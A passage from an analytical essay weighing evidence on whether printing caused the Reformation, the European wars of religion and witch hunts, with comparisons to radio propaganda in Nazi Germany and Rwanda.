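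That comparison is misleading because printers went where they could find customers, in large cities, university towns and the seats of bishops. These places often had powerful clergy who resisted Luther. Many cities with presses were also in Italy or Spain, where no city turned Protestant. Separating cities by size gives a different result. Among cities of at least 10,000 people, 24.8% of those with a press became Protestant, compared with 16.5% of those without, though this gap is small enough to be due to chance.

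Rubin then adjusted for population, self-government, universities, bishops, access to water, trade, region, and distance from Wittenberg and from Zwingli's Zurich. After these adjustments, cities with a press were 11 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. He could not adjust for literacy before printing arrived, because nobody knows how many people in each city could read. Literate cities attracted printers, and since many of the literate were churchmen, those cities may have been slower to convert. In that case the adjusted comparison would understate the effect of the press.

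To get around this, Rubin used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. If two cities were the same size and type and equally far from Wittenberg and Zurich, but one was twice as far from Mainz as the other, the closer one was more likely to have a press by 1500, because Gutenberg's associates spread outward from Mainz. If the closer city was also more likely to become Protestant, and distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing, then the press must be responsible for the difference.

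In the preprint, doubling the distance from Mainz lowers a city's chance of having a press by about 13 points. Suppose it also lowers the chance of being Protestant by 4 points. Those 4 points would have to come from the 13 in every hundred cities that lacked a press because of the added distance, so having a press would raise a city's chance of being Protestant by 4 divided by 13, or about 31 points. Rubin's calculation is more elaborate but uses the same idea.

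The table gives the preprint's results in percentage points. The ranges in the last column, calculated from Rubin's standard errors, show how uncertain each estimate is.

| Protestant by | Cities compared | Effect of a press, after adjustments only | Effect of a press, using distance from Mainz | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 200 | 0.1 | 52.1 | 33 to 71 |
| 1560 | 361 | 9.4 | 43.6 | 19 to 68 |
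| 1600 | 316 | 11.0 | 28.7 | 1 to 56 |

The sample is smaller than 756 because Rubin had to leave out regions where every city had the same religion.

The effect of an early press shrinks over time. Rubin explains that it gave a city a head start, and other cities later caught up. More towns acquired presses, princes imposed their own choices, and the Catholic church began to win cities back. Among German-speaking cities, six of the ten that printed most in the 1490s were Protestant by 1530, compared with a third overall. By 1600 the overall share had risen to 71%, which left much less room for the top printing cities to be ahead.

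The 1600 figure, the one people usually quote, is the weakest of the three, with a range from almost nothing to more than half. When Rubin tried another statistical method, the 1600 estimate turned slightly negative, though it was too imprecise to mean much. The evidence that presses sped up the early Reformation is better than the evidence that they determined which cities were Protestant in 1600.

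The estimate also applies more to smaller towns than to large cities such as Cologne and Nuremberg, which would have acquired a press wherever Gutenberg had lived. Distance from Mainz mainly affected whether smaller towns acquired one.

### Other routes from Mainz to religion

This method depends on the assumption that distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing. Rubin tested this as far as he could. After his adjustments, cities near Mainz were no more likely than others to be self-governing, to have a bishop or to lie on water, and they did not grow faster in the fifteenth or sixteenth century. But Dittmar, using different data, found that cities closer to Mainz grew faster in the sixteenth century.

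No such check can account for factors that nobody recorded, and these could make Rubin's figure too low or too high. Albrecht of Brandenburg, the archbishop of Mainz, had provoked Luther by selling indulgences, and several other bishops ruled territories nearby. If living near these bishops kept cities Catholic, the figure is too low. But the Rhine was also one of Europe's busiest trade routes. If merchants and travelers spread the new ideas along it by word of mouth, some of the apparent effect of presses is really due to the river, and the figure is too high. Rubin's adjustments for waterways and nearby markets deal with part of this problem.

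A city near Mainz also had neighbors with presses and could buy pamphlets from them, so the estimate may partly measure the effect of living in a region full of printers rather than having a local press. That would still be evidence that print was a cause. Cantoni's point about neighboring princes is a more serious problem, because if conversion spread from one territory to the next, cities close together would share a religion for reasons unrelated to printing. In their 2016 survey, Becker and colleagues, including Rubin, recommend that economists pay more attention to historical context when choosing and defending their instruments.

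### The skeptics

The German historian Bernd Moeller argued, "No printing, no Reformation." Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who wrote a classic history of the book in 1958, considered printing very important but dismissed "the ridiculous thesis that the Reformation was the child of the printing press". Rubin quotes them as opponents of his view, but his own data partly support them. Of the 256 cities in his sample that were Protestant by 1600, 203 had no press in 1500. Of the 178 cities in the sample that did have a press in 1500, 125 were Catholic in 1600, including Cologne, one of the largest printing centers in Germany, and Mainz, where Gutenberg had set up his press.

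Reformers such as the Hussites had built movements without print. The 2016 survey lists other causes that economists and sociologists have tested. Ottoman attacks kept the emperor's forces busy while Protestantism became established, and cities with saints' shrines or many monasteries were less likely to leave the Catholic Church. Printing could be an important cause alongside these, but Moeller claimed in his slogan that it was indispensable. A comparison between cities cannot establish that, because every city in the sample was in a Europe that already had printing, and even those without a press could receive preachers who had read Luther elsewhere.

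Robert Scribner, a social historian of the Reformation, argued that scholars paid too much attention to reading. Most Germans were illiterate, and they learned of the new ideas from sermons, songs, conversation and pictures. He also doubted that the Reformation as such had mass support, and thought that historians should look for the leaders and militants who made it happen. His objection is strong against the idea that ordinary people read Luther and changed their minds, but weaker against Rubin's estimate, which includes any effect of a press, whether people read its products, heard them from a pulpit or looked at the woodcuts. Presses printed the pictures too, and many of the preachers got their arguments from pamphlets. In the preprint's one direct test of pamphlets, 43% of the German-speaking cities that had produced religious pamphlets by 1530 were Protestant that year, against 30%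 of the others, a gap that could easily be chance.

Another problem, raised by Andrew Pettegree and Matthew Hall, is that nearly all of this evidence comes from Germany. They found that the printing trade was organized very differently across Europe. Germany had many medium-sized printing towns under many different rulers, so a printer silenced by one authority could often find another that would tolerate him. In France, printing was concentrated in Paris and Lyon, and the king's judges and the university's theologians watched over the Paris trade. French Protestants got many of their books from Geneva. Pettegree and Hall concluded that France departed from the German pattern in almost every respect, and that print was not naturally suited to Protestantism. On this view, the printing press helped Luther as much as it did because he lived in the Holy Roman Empire. Yet France later had thirty-six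 years of religious war, even though Protestants had a much weaker hold on the press there.

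## How far printing was to blame for the wars of religion

There is fairly good evidence that print helped to divide the church in Germany in the 1520s, but as the French wars suggest, this does not show that print caused the fighting. Rubin's estimates measure whether a city became Protestant, not whether anyone fought over it. Division also did not always lead to war. After the Peace of Augsburg, Germany went 63 years without a general war, its longest peace until the present one, which began in 1945.

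That comparison comes from *The 30 Years' War (1618-48) and the Second Defenestration of Prague*, a lecture by Peter Wilson (2018), an Oxford historian of war. He also explains that religious division was dangerous because Europeans of the time believed in a single religious truth and wanted law and government to rest on it. In most kingdoms the king decided which confession was true, so anyone of another confession looked like a potential rebel. A quarrel over taxes or who should rule could then draw in whole congregations.

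Conversion also gave princes property to fight for, because a Lutheran prince could take over the monasteries in his lands. Cantoni et al. (2018) found that in Protestant regions new construction shifted from churches to palaces and administrative buildings, a sign of the growing wealth of secular lords. Catholic clergy sued for their property in the Empire's supreme court, but Protestant princes rejected its authority in such cases. In 1531 several of them formed a defensive alliance, the Schmalkaldic League, and in 1546 Charles V went to war with it. Pamphleteers took sides, but the war grew out of quarrels over religion, property and the emperor's powers that were by then fifteen years old.

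### The Peasants' War

The best evidence that print widened a war comes from the German Peasants' War of 1524–25. It began when the countess of Lupfen ordered her peasants at Stühlingen, near the Black Forest, to collect snail shells for thread bobbins in the middle of the 1524 harvest. They rebelled and sent the imperial court a list of sixty-two complaints. That autumn other villages drew up their own lists, about hunting rights, wild boars that ruined the crops, and lords who punished serfs for marrying outside the estate. Lyndal Roper, in *Emotions and the German Peasants' War of 1524–6*, describes how the movement grew over the winter, when peasants visited one another at night and could talk in inns and in the heated rooms where women gathered to spin.

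Printers then spread some of these local documents much further. In October 1524 the village of Wendelstein told its new pastor that he was the community's servant and not its lord. A Nuremberg printer published the contract, and other villages could copy its terms. Around the end of February 1525, townsmen in Memmingen drew up the Twelve Articles. They demanded the right to appoint preachers, free hunting and fishing, and an end to serfdom, and cited biblical passages in support. Printers in Augsburg and elsewhere produced 25,000 copies, according to *Summer of Fire and Blood*, a London Review of Books review of Roper's history of the war. A village with a grievance against one abbot now shared a program with villages it had never dealt with. As the rebel bands marched, their scribes used the articles' language in handwritten letters to ask the next town whether it was with them or against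 them.

In a talk reported in the University of Siegen's *The Peasants' War. A media event*, the church historian Thomas Kaufmann said he thought the media had started the war. He pointed out that printed astrological forecasts had predicted peasant risings for 1524, and that the war was the first major military event in Europe that the media had accompanied. In *Der Bauernkrieg*, a review of Kaufmann's book, Martina Fuchs (2026) accepts that printed works, along with personal contacts, helped the revolt to spread, but she has reservations about the claim that printed works caused it.

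Her reservations are sound. Print probably helped to join the revolts of 1524 and 1525 together, but it did not start them. The peasants of Stühlingen rose eight months before anyone wrote the Twelve Articles, and those of the abbot of Kempten rose at New Year, also before the Articles. German peasants had rebelled several times between 1493 and 1517, when the country already had plenty of presses, and those revolts stayed small. By 1525 the rebels also had Luther's language of Christian freedom, which turned complaints about one landlord into an attack on lordship itself.

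The lords had printers too. Fuchs reports that most of the roughly 250 printed works about the war came from supporters of the Reformation or criticized the peasants. Luther, the most printed author, called the rebels "mad dogs" and told the lords that killing them was godly work. By the end of June 1525 the princes' troops had largely crushed the revolt.

### France and the Netherlands

In France, printed posters did provoke the crown directly. One night in October 1534, Protestants put up posters against the Catholic mass in Paris and other towns, including one on the door of the king's bedchamber. Francis I, who until then had been fairly tolerant of the reformers, had several of the people involved burned. Persecution grew worse under his son, Henry II.

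But the civil war came twenty-eight years later, after a crisis over who would govern. Henry II died of a jousting wound in 1559 and left the throne to a boy of fifteen. The strongly Catholic Guise family competed for control with the Montmorency family and with the prince of Condé, a convert to the Reformed church. By then France had about two million Reformed Protestants, including much of the nobility, so Condé's faction could raise an army. In March 1562 the duke of Guise's men killed Protestants at worship in Wassy. Condé seized Orléans and published a declaration that he was fighting to free the king from the Guises. Spain helped the Catholics, and England and later the Dutch helped the Protestants.

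Pamphlets mattered more once the fighting had started. In 1572 Catholic mobs killed an estimated 5,000 to 30,000 Protestants in the St. Bartholomew's Day massacre and the killings that followed. Protestant lawyers such as François Hotman then published arguments that a people could depose its king. After 1584, when a Protestant became heir to the throne, the Catholic League took up similar arguments, and in 1589 its preachers and printers in Paris were calling for the overthrow of Henry III. A friar stabbed him to death that August. Such writing gave each side reasons to reject compromise and keep fighting.

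The Dutch Revolt followed a similar course. In 1566 several hundred nobles petitioned for milder heresy laws, and crowds smashed images in churches. Philip II of Spain, who ruled the Netherlands, sent an army. Its commander's executions and new taxes turned many Catholics against Philip as well. William of Orange, who led the revolt, used print to look for allies. When Philip put a bounty on him in 1580, Orange answered with an *Apology* that his supporters published in several languages and sent to the courts of Europe. The war lasted from 1568 to 1648, with a twelve-year truce, and the rebels could not have kept fighting without their own money and towns.

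### The Thirty Years' War

Of all the wars of religion, the deadliest was the Thirty Years War, and print is hardest to find among its causes. Wilson begins with the lands ruled by bishops, abbots and other churchmen, which made up about a seventh of the Empire. The Peace of Augsburg reserved these territories for Catholics, in deliberately vague terms. Princely families had long used them to provide for younger sons, and Protestant families did not want to give this up. They also feared, correctly, that Catholic bishops would always outvote them in the Empire's institutions. The dispute had already held up the work of the supreme court by 1608, when the diet broke up without agreement.

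The emperor might have settled the matter, but the Austrian Habsburgs were short of money and divided. They needed taxes to defend the border against the Ottoman Empire, and the nobles who granted the taxes, many of them Protestants, demanded religious freedoms in return. When the archdukes quarreled over the succession between 1608 and 1611, they made more concessions to win support. Then Archduke Ferdinand, who had become the heir by 1617, began to reserve new court and army posts for Catholics. On 23 May 1618 a group of Protestant nobles in Bohemia threw three Habsburg officials out of a window of Prague Castle. All three survived. The nobles knew they were a minority and hoped to force the moderates to choose a side.

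The revolt might have stayed within Bohemia. The rebels gave the crown to Frederick V of the Palatinate, a Reformed prince, and lost the decisive battle in November 1620. Ferdinand, now emperor, confiscated his defeated enemies' land on a huge scale. Exiles with nothing to lose then joined any foreign army that would take them. Spain supported Austria because it wanted help against the Dutch, who therefore paid Austria's enemies. Denmark invaded in 1625 to protect its interest in the German church lands, Sweden followed in 1630 to enlarge its Baltic empire, and Catholic France openly joined the Protestant side in 1635.

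Printers sold a great deal of news about the Thirty Years War, and Protestant pamphlets about the sack of Magdeburg in 1631 probably made it easier for Sweden to win German allies. But no pamphlet campaign comparable to that of the 1520s preceded the war. Wilson writes on Rorotoko, a site where authors discuss their books, that every party appealed for help in 1618, but few did so on religious grounds and most cited their constitutional rights.

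### How many people died

According to a publisher's description of Roper's book in Boost Insights' *Summer of Fire and Blood*, 70,000 to 100,000 peasants were killed in just over two months during the Peasants' War. Peter Marshall, in *Down with the Ox Tax!*, treats 100,000 as the upper limit. Most of the dead were killed in one-sided battles and in the reprisals afterwards.

The French wars killed between two and four million people over thirty-six years, including those who died of famine and disease. The range is wide because France had no census, so historians have to work from patchy parish and tax records.

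*The Thirty Years War* (Wilson, 2010) estimates that the war killed at least five million people in the Holy Roman Empire, about a fifth of its population. Of these, 1.8 million were soldiers and at least 3.2 million were civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross gives a range of 4 to 12 million deaths, with about 450,000 people killed in combat.

Some historians defend much higher proportions. In 1940 Günther Franz estimated that Germany had lost about 40% of its rural population and 33% of its townspeople. Quentin Outram (2001), in *The Socio-Economic Relations of Warfare and the Military Mortality Crises*, thinks these figures are broadly right because a later study of some 850 communities, based mainly on parish registers, supports them. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Franz's percentages imply a loss of nearly 6 million out of perhaps 15 million Germans,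 whereas Wilson's 5 million is a fifth of about 25 million people in the whole Empire.

Battle accounted for little of this loss. Outram puts combat deaths at no more than about 5% of the total, and even the ICRC's figure would be only 9% of Wilson's 5 million. To find the other causes, Outram took a one-in-four sample of places from a nineteenth-century catalog of mass deaths in Germany. In the 348 reports between 1618 and 1648, the cause given was plague in 64%, hunger in 12%, typhus and similar fevers in 4%, and military action in only 3%. These are shares of reports, not deaths, so a plague that killed thousands counts the same as a massacre of thirty.

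Germany would have had plague and bad harvests even without the war. Using another researcher's simulations, Outram estimates that fifty years of ordinary peacetime hazards could have produced anything from a 37% fall in population to a 3% rise. The middle of that very wide range is a 17% fall, so the war probably did not cause every death in the totals, but it clearly caused a great many. Armies and refugees spread infection, and soldiers took the food. Reports of hunger began to climb before the harvest failed in 1635, and the catalog described the 1634 harvests as sufficient only where troops and mice had spared the fields. The worst years came after the Swedish invasion. The death toll therefore depended heavily on foreign intervention and on how long the armies stayed, both of which were only distantly connected to anything a printer did in 1520.

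### Were they wars of religion?

Historians disagree about whether religion was the main issue in these wars. Wilson (2008) argues that the Thirty Years' War was neither inevitable nor the result of irreconcilable religious hatred. In his view, tension in the Empire happened to coincide with a crisis in the Habsburg family. The two sides did not divide neatly by confession. Most Lutheran princes stayed neutral, tried to stay neutral, or backed the Catholic emperor, and a Calvinist commanded the emperor's army in 1647–48. The Bohemian rebels preferred to ask the Muslim sultan for troops rather than arm their own peasants.

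The theologian William Cavanaugh extended this argument to the whole period in *The Myth of Religious Violence* (2009). He lists many cases in which members of one church fought each other or allied with members of another. Maurice of Saxony, a Lutheran, for instance, fought for Charles V against the Schmalkaldic League and received his Lutheran cousin's title of elector. Cavanaugh also argues that people in the sixteenth century did not separate religion from politics as modern writers do, and that rulers' efforts to build stronger states caused much of the violence.

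Axel Gotthard holds that by 1608 the Empire had split into two religious camps that could no longer talk to each other, because each feared that a political concession would endanger souls. Wilson, in *The Thirty Years War 1618-48*, a review of recent histories, compares this with rival views. Herfried Münkler calls religion an "accelerator" of political disputes, Johannes Burkhardt sees a war over state-building, and Georg Schmidt sees a constitutional conflict that got out of control. Wilson's evidence against Gotthard is strong. The Protestant Union of 1608, supposedly one of the two camps, never recruited most of the Lutheran members of the Empire, and its founding charter had to include a request that Lutheran and Calvinist clergy not stir up hatred of each other. The Union had collapsed by 1621 without formally fighting the Catholic League.

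France better supports the view that belief was the main cause. Natalie Zemon Davis showed in a 1973 essay that Catholic and Protestant crowds often acted as if they were cleansing the community when they burned books, smashed images and mutilated bodies in imitation of religious rites. Denis Crouzet later explained much of the Catholic violence by fear of the Last Judgment. A quarrel between noble families does not explain why neighbors killed each other in this way. Belief could also matter in wars where Catholics and Protestants were allies, just as ideology mattered a great deal in the Second World War even though the United States and Britain fought beside Stalin.

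How much print was to blame depends partly on this dispute. Presses printed enormous quantities of religious argument, but if land and succession drove the Thirty Years' War, much of that output did little to cause it. Print may have done more to shape how people remembered the war. According to Wilson, it was mostly polemicists and commentators far from the fighting who saw it as a struggle between Protestants and Catholics, and mainly Protestant authors made that the standard account in the fifty years after 1648. If belief drove the French massacres, pamphlets are a more plausible cause there, though sermons and processions are plausible causes too.

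### War without print, and print without war

The Hussites, followers of the Czech preacher Jan Hus, fought a religious war that ended before Gutenberg had a press. A church council had Hus burned at the stake in 1415, and four years later his followers took up arms in Bohemia. They defeated a series of crusades and raided as far as the Baltic coast. Bohemia had broken with Rome about a century before Luther, and many Bohemians still belonged to churches descended from the Hussite movement when the Thirty Years' War began there in 1618.

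Those who stress the role of print reply that Hus's movement stayed in and around Bohemia because it lacked the press, whereas Luther's crossed the Empire in a few years. They have a point, since copying by hand could not have matched the sales of Luther's early writings. But handwritten books had already carried John Wyclif's ideas from Oxford to Prague, where they influenced Hus, and the Hussites sent manifestos abroad in German. Many foreigners heard the message, but few converted. Hus had preached in Czech, and German speakers often saw the movement as hostile to them. Luther wrote in German, the language of the printers and princes around him, and a powerful prince protected him.

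The economist Murat Iyigun offers another reason for Luther's success, the Ottoman threat. *Luther and Suleyman* (Iyigun 2008) uses data on violent conflicts between 1401 and 1700 to show that Protestant and Catholic forces fought each other less when the Ottomans were more militarily active in Europe. Around the start of the sixteenth century, Ottoman conquests reduced the number of new conflicts among Europeans by roughly 25%, and each battle with the Ottomans shortened conflicts within Europe by more than half. His later book, *War, Peace, and Prosperity in the Name of God*, explains that rulers had crushed earlier heresies but could not spare the resources to crush Luther's. Rubin regards this as compatible with his own theory, since the Ottoman threat helps to explain when the Reformation succeeded and the press helps to explain where.

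The dates mostly fit. The Ottomans besieged Vienna in 1529, while Lutheranism was taking root, and Charles V attacked the Schmalkaldic League in 1546, soon after making a truce with the sultan. The Habsburgs made peace with the Ottomans in 1606, twelve years before the revolt in Prague. But the emperor who fought the Hussites was also king of Hungary and had Ottoman armies on his border, though they were a smaller threat than the one Charles faced. Hus and Luther differed in their access to presses, their language, their protectors and the pressure on their enemies, so we cannot tell from comparing the two men how much each difference mattered.

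Italy took up printing as eagerly as Germany in the 1470s, and Spain had presses in many cities, but neither had a civil war between Catholics and Protestants. Spain did fight a brutal war from 1568 to 1571 against the Moriscos, descendants of Muslims it had forced to convert, but that conflict came from conquest and persecution. In both countries the authorities suppressed Protestants before they could win over a prince or an army. It is reasonable to argue that printing leads to war only where rulers are too weak or divided to suppress dissent, but then that weakness or division is also a cause.

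China and Korea printed long before Europe did, but had no equivalent of its wars between confessions. Neither had a single church with authority over its rulers for a reformer to split. The Taiping Rebellion (1850–64) in China was a large, much later exception. This civil war killed at least 20 million people, and its leader took some of his ideas from a Christian tract that a Chinese convert had printed.

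### What "print caused the wars" can mean

Printing was neither necessary nor sufficient for religious war, but it may have made some conflicts larger or longer. The Hussites fought their wars before Europe had the press. Italy and Spain had presses but no religious wars, and the Empire had presses throughout 63 years of peace. The case that print made a conflict larger or longer is good for the Peasants' War, in which a printed program reached villages that had been complaining separately. It is plausible for France and the Netherlands, where printed propaganda helped parties hold together and find allies, although nobody can say how many years of fighting it added.

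Printing contributed to the Thirty Years' War mostly indirectly. It helped to create Protestant territories, whose princes went to war a century later over land, offices and votes. The Habsburgs' marriages and the wording of the Peace of Augsburg were also causes in this sense. This is a much smaller role than Harari gives print when he claims that religious wars were among its main effects.

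## How new media helped persecution spread: witch-hunting manuals and radio

Harari named witch hunts and religious wars among the main effects of early print. The claim about witch hunts is easier to test, because researchers can match court records to the dates and places of printing. Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, cite an estimate that European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was much older than print. Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, point out that people already wanted witch trials in 1258, when Pope Alexander IV had to issue a rule to prevent them. Courts in the western Alps were hunting witches in the 1420s, before Gutenberg's press, but large hunts became widespread only after printing. The first printed handbook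 for witch-hunters, the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), appeared in 1487.

### The *Malleus Maleficarum*

Heinrich Kramer, who wrote the *Malleus*, was a Dominican friar and an inquisitor, an official who investigated heresy for the church. In 1484 a chaplain in Ravensburg, in southern Germany, called him in to advise on a group of women blamed for strange weather and an outbreak of plague. His investigation led to the execution of two of them. *The book that taught us to think of witches as women* (Millar and Spinks, 2026) describes how, the next year in Innsbruck, he accused Helena Scheuberin, a prosperous citizen's wife who had mocked him and refused to attend his sermons. A senior official stopped him from questioning her about her sexual history, the trial broke down, and Kramer had to leave the city, after which he wrote his book.

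Kramer took his theory from theologians and inquisitors of the preceding decades, who held that witches had made pacts with the devil and joined an organized conspiracy against the church, the government and Christian society. Under this theory, a woman whose neighbors blamed her for a failed harvest was one of many secret enemies, and a ruler who ignored her was neglecting his duty.

The book also looked official. Kramer printed it with a papal bull against witchcraft, an approval from the theologians of Cologne and an imperial decree. The pope had issued the bull in 1484, before the book appeared, so it supported witch-hunting in general and not this book. The supposed co-author, a Cologne professor named Jacob Sprenger, probably wrote none of it.

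Above all, judges could use Kramer's manual. Earlier books on witchcraft, such as Johannes Nider's *Formicarius*, mostly diagnosed moral problems and recommended religious instruction, whereas Kramer explained how to investigate, question and convict. He wanted secular courts as well as inquisitors to prosecute witches, and he approved of torture, hearsay evidence and indefinite detention, which normal procedure forbade. These methods tended to confirm his theory of witchcraft, because people under torture confessed to pacts with the devil.

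Nuremberg's city council consulted the book as early as 1489, and officials in Trier used it to justify trials in the early 1580s. Printers in nine cities produced 28 editions, about half of them by 1520 and the rest between 1574 and 1620. Most books of the time had only one edition.

### Which cities started trying witches

Doten-Snitker and colleagues followed 553 cities and towns in and around the Holy Roman Empire from 1400 to 1650. For each year, they recorded whether a city held its first witch trial, and dropped the city from the data once it had. They then estimated how the odds of a first trial varied with the number of editions of the *Malleus* published in the previous ten years, how many people other cities had tried, trade links, religious battles, the weather and the form of city government. Only about a quarter of the cities ever held a trial.

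On average, printers had produced 1.09 editions over the previous ten years. When they had produced 2.82 (one standard deviation more), a city's odds of holding its first trial were 29.7% higher, though the plausible range is wide, from 3% to 73%. In the busiest ten years, printers produced seven editions, which by the same formula would make the odds about 2.4 times those of an average year.

Even after a 29.7% rise, a city's chance of holding its first trial in any given year was still very small. In the model, the additional editions raised an ordinary city's chance from about 1 in 12,000 to about 1 in 9,400. Out of a thousand such cities, about eight would hold a first trial within a century at the lower rate and about eleven at the higher one. Some cities were far more prone to trials, so the average across the whole sample was higher, at roughly one first trial per 900 years of city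 history. Even at that rate, the additional editions would add only about three first trials per thousand cities in a decade.

Neighboring cities had more influence than books. With the total for the whole region held constant, a city's odds of a first trial were about 3.4 times as high when the number of people tried nearby was one standard deviation higher. The odds were also 27% higher for cities with one standard deviation more direct trade links, and about twelve times as high for cities whose trading partners were one standard deviation better connected, though this last estimate is very uncertain.

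Free and imperial cities, which largely governed themselves, had nearly five times the odds of other cities. Members of the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading cities run by merchants, had odds at least 82% lower than non-members. Merchants may have been harder to persuade, but their cities also lay mostly in the north and east, away from the worst of the religious fighting.

Doten-Snitker and colleagues call the association with printing modest. They know where and when each edition was printed, but not how many copies were made or where they went, and they expect that better data would show a stronger link. However, distance from the place of printing made no difference in their results, which fits poorly with an explanation based on books because the book trade was largely local. They answer that the *Malleus* circulated far from where it was printed. If so, the estimate depends entirely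 on timing, because the number of recent editions was the same for every city in a given year. Any factor missing from the model that encouraged persecution in the same decades would look like an effect of the book.

Printers may also have been responding to demand. Doten-Snitker and colleagues reply that the cities that printed the *Malleus* should then have held plenty of trials, but only five of the nine held any, and three of those five held none after 1489. This is a good argument against local demand. But the book traveled well, so printers could also produce it for customers elsewhere, and the dates suggest that some did. In the records that Leeson and Russ collected, there were hardly any trials around 1500, more than a decade after the book appeared. The number rose steeply from about 1555, nearly twenty years before printers took up the *Malleus* again in 1574.

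### Competition between churches

The economists Leeson and Russ attribute the witch trials to rivalry between Catholics and Protestants. In their account, both sides wanted to win over undecided Christians, and prosecuting witches advertised a church's power to protect people from the devil. In Spain, Italy and Portugal, the Catholic church had no serious rival and did not need to advertise, so its inquisitors concentrated on heretics. Courts mostly tried members of their own denomination, which fits this explanation better than the idea that churches used the trials to attack each other.

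They collected records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. They used 424 battles in the wars of religion to measure how intensely the churches competed. Between 1500 and 1699, each additional battle in a country in a decade was associated with about 8% more people tried. When they compared each country only with itself over time, the figure fell to about 3%. Battles did not predict trials one or two decades earlier, which is some reassurance that the link is real. Cold weather, a popular explanation for the trials because people thought witches could ruin harvests, had no clear effect in their data or in those of Doten-Snitker and colleagues.

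Leeson and Russ use battles as a rough measure of competition for worshippers only because nobody has systematic figures for how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each place. Switzerland had four battles and tried 9,796 people, while the Netherlands had 54 battles and tried 369. Doten-Snitker and colleagues, who used the same trial records, found that a first trial was more likely when there were more battles overall, but less likely when the battles were close to the city. There is no obvious reason why churches would compete less for people who lived near the fighting, but a town with an army outside it may have been too busy to hold witch trials.

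The two explanations are compatible. At Christmas 1628, Protestants in Wertheim petitioned their count to prosecute more witches because Catholic Bamberg and Würzburg were doing so, and he agreed. They were probably both competing with their neighbors and learning from them. Print had helped create the rival churches, so it may also have contributed to the trials indirectly. But the evidence that it contributed directly, through the manuals, is too weak to count witch hunts among its main effects.

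### German radio before and after Hitler

Economists have better evidence about radio, because they can calculate how well people in each place could receive a station. In Germany they can also compare radio's effects under opposing governments. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) divides the early history of German radio into three periods. Until 1929, stations broadcast mainly nonpolitical programs such as music, lectures and weather. From 1929 the government of the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded in 1919, added political news and speeches in its own favor and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. The third period began when Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the stations. He had never had access to radio before, and he spoke on it sixteen times in the five weeks before the March election.

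Adena and colleagues calculated radio signal strength in more than 900 districts at each national election from 1928 to 1933. They compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with better and worse reception. In 1928, when radio was still nonpolitical, reception was not significantly related to the Nazi vote.

Radio's effect on the Nazi vote depended on who controlled the broadcasts. While the Weimar government did, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was good. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, instead of 18.2%. They estimate that in March 1933, after the Nazi takeover, the party would have won 41.0% without radio, instead of 43.9%. That difference of 2.9 percentage points is about a quarter of what the party had gained since the previous November.

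Later in the 1930s, Nazi broadcasts also increased persecution. Where reception was better, people sent more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and the authorities deported more Jews to concentration camps before 1942, mostly after denunciations by other Germans. The effect was strongest in places with a long history of antisemitism, which the researchers measured partly by whether townspeople had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. The propaganda backfired in places that had had a sizable Jewish community but little history of antisemitism, where better reception went with fewer deportations and letters. If the broadcasts had only informed people that they could persecute Jews without punishment, they should not have reduced persecution anywhere, so at least some of the effect must have come from listeners accepting or rejecting the message.

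The main weakness of the German study is that broadcasters put their transmitters in or near big cities, where they could reach the most listeners. Much of Germany is also too flat for hills to have blocked the signal roughly at random. Adena and colleagues therefore had to adjust for distance to large cities, population, occupations and earlier voting, and they could have missed something. The reversal in 1933 makes this less worrying, since a permanent difference between well-connected and remote districts would not by itself help the Nazis' opponents under one government and the Nazis under the next. But the Nazis also arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings during the 1933 campaign. Some historians think propaganda added little to the other causes of the Nazis' rise, and a gain of 2.9 points is small enough that these historians could be largely right.

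### RTLM in Rwanda

Radio reception varies more across Rwanda's hills than across Germany's plains, which helps researchers study the effects of broadcasts. In July 1993 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority set up a radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM). In April 1994 someone shot down the president's plane, Hutu extremists seized the government, and over the next three months soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi and referred to them as cockroaches. It also made clear that the government would not punish killers, and threatened Hutu who refused to take part.

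In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much killing the station caused. He used maps of the terrain and details of RTLM's two transmitters to calculate how much of each of 1,065 villages could receive it. He then compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, adjusting for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill blocked the signal, which should have been unrelated to how much the villagers hated their neighbors. To measure participation, he counted the people whom local courts later prosecuted for violent crimes in the genocide, about 510,000 in all.

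A typical increase in coverage (one standard deviation) raised participation by 12–13%. Nationwide, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes the participation of about 51,000 people, or 10% of those prosecuted, to the broadcasts. He estimates that RTLM drew about 6,000 people into the militias through reception in their own villages and another 16,000 through reception in neighboring villages up to ten kilometers away. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a few influential people, who then recruited others face to face. He found no such spread between villages for killings by people outside the militias.

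He also checked whether radio in general, rather than RTLM in particular, had caused the violence. Radio Rwanda, the government's station, was much less extreme than RTLM, and villages that could receive it had no more perpetrators than villages that could not.

The figure of 51,000 is uncertain. Courts had fewer witnesses where killers left few survivors, so prosecutions may understate the violence in the worst places. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore also used a household survey, which showed more deaths among the children of women who lived in villages with good reception. It was harder to account for who listened to RTLM. Nobody had recorded this, so he could measure only where people were able to hear it. About a third of households owned a radio, and people may have heard the broadcasts at a neighbor's house or ignored them at home.

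The political scientist Scott Straus argues that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (Good Authority, 2011), a blog post about an early version of Yanagizawa-Drott's study, notes that the study's method cannot disprove Straus's argument. Every village that Yanagizawa-Drott compared was in a country whose government was organizing a genocide. His estimate therefore measures how much RTLM added to the killing, but not whether the same broadcasts would have started any in a country at peace.

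### Content, control and official backing

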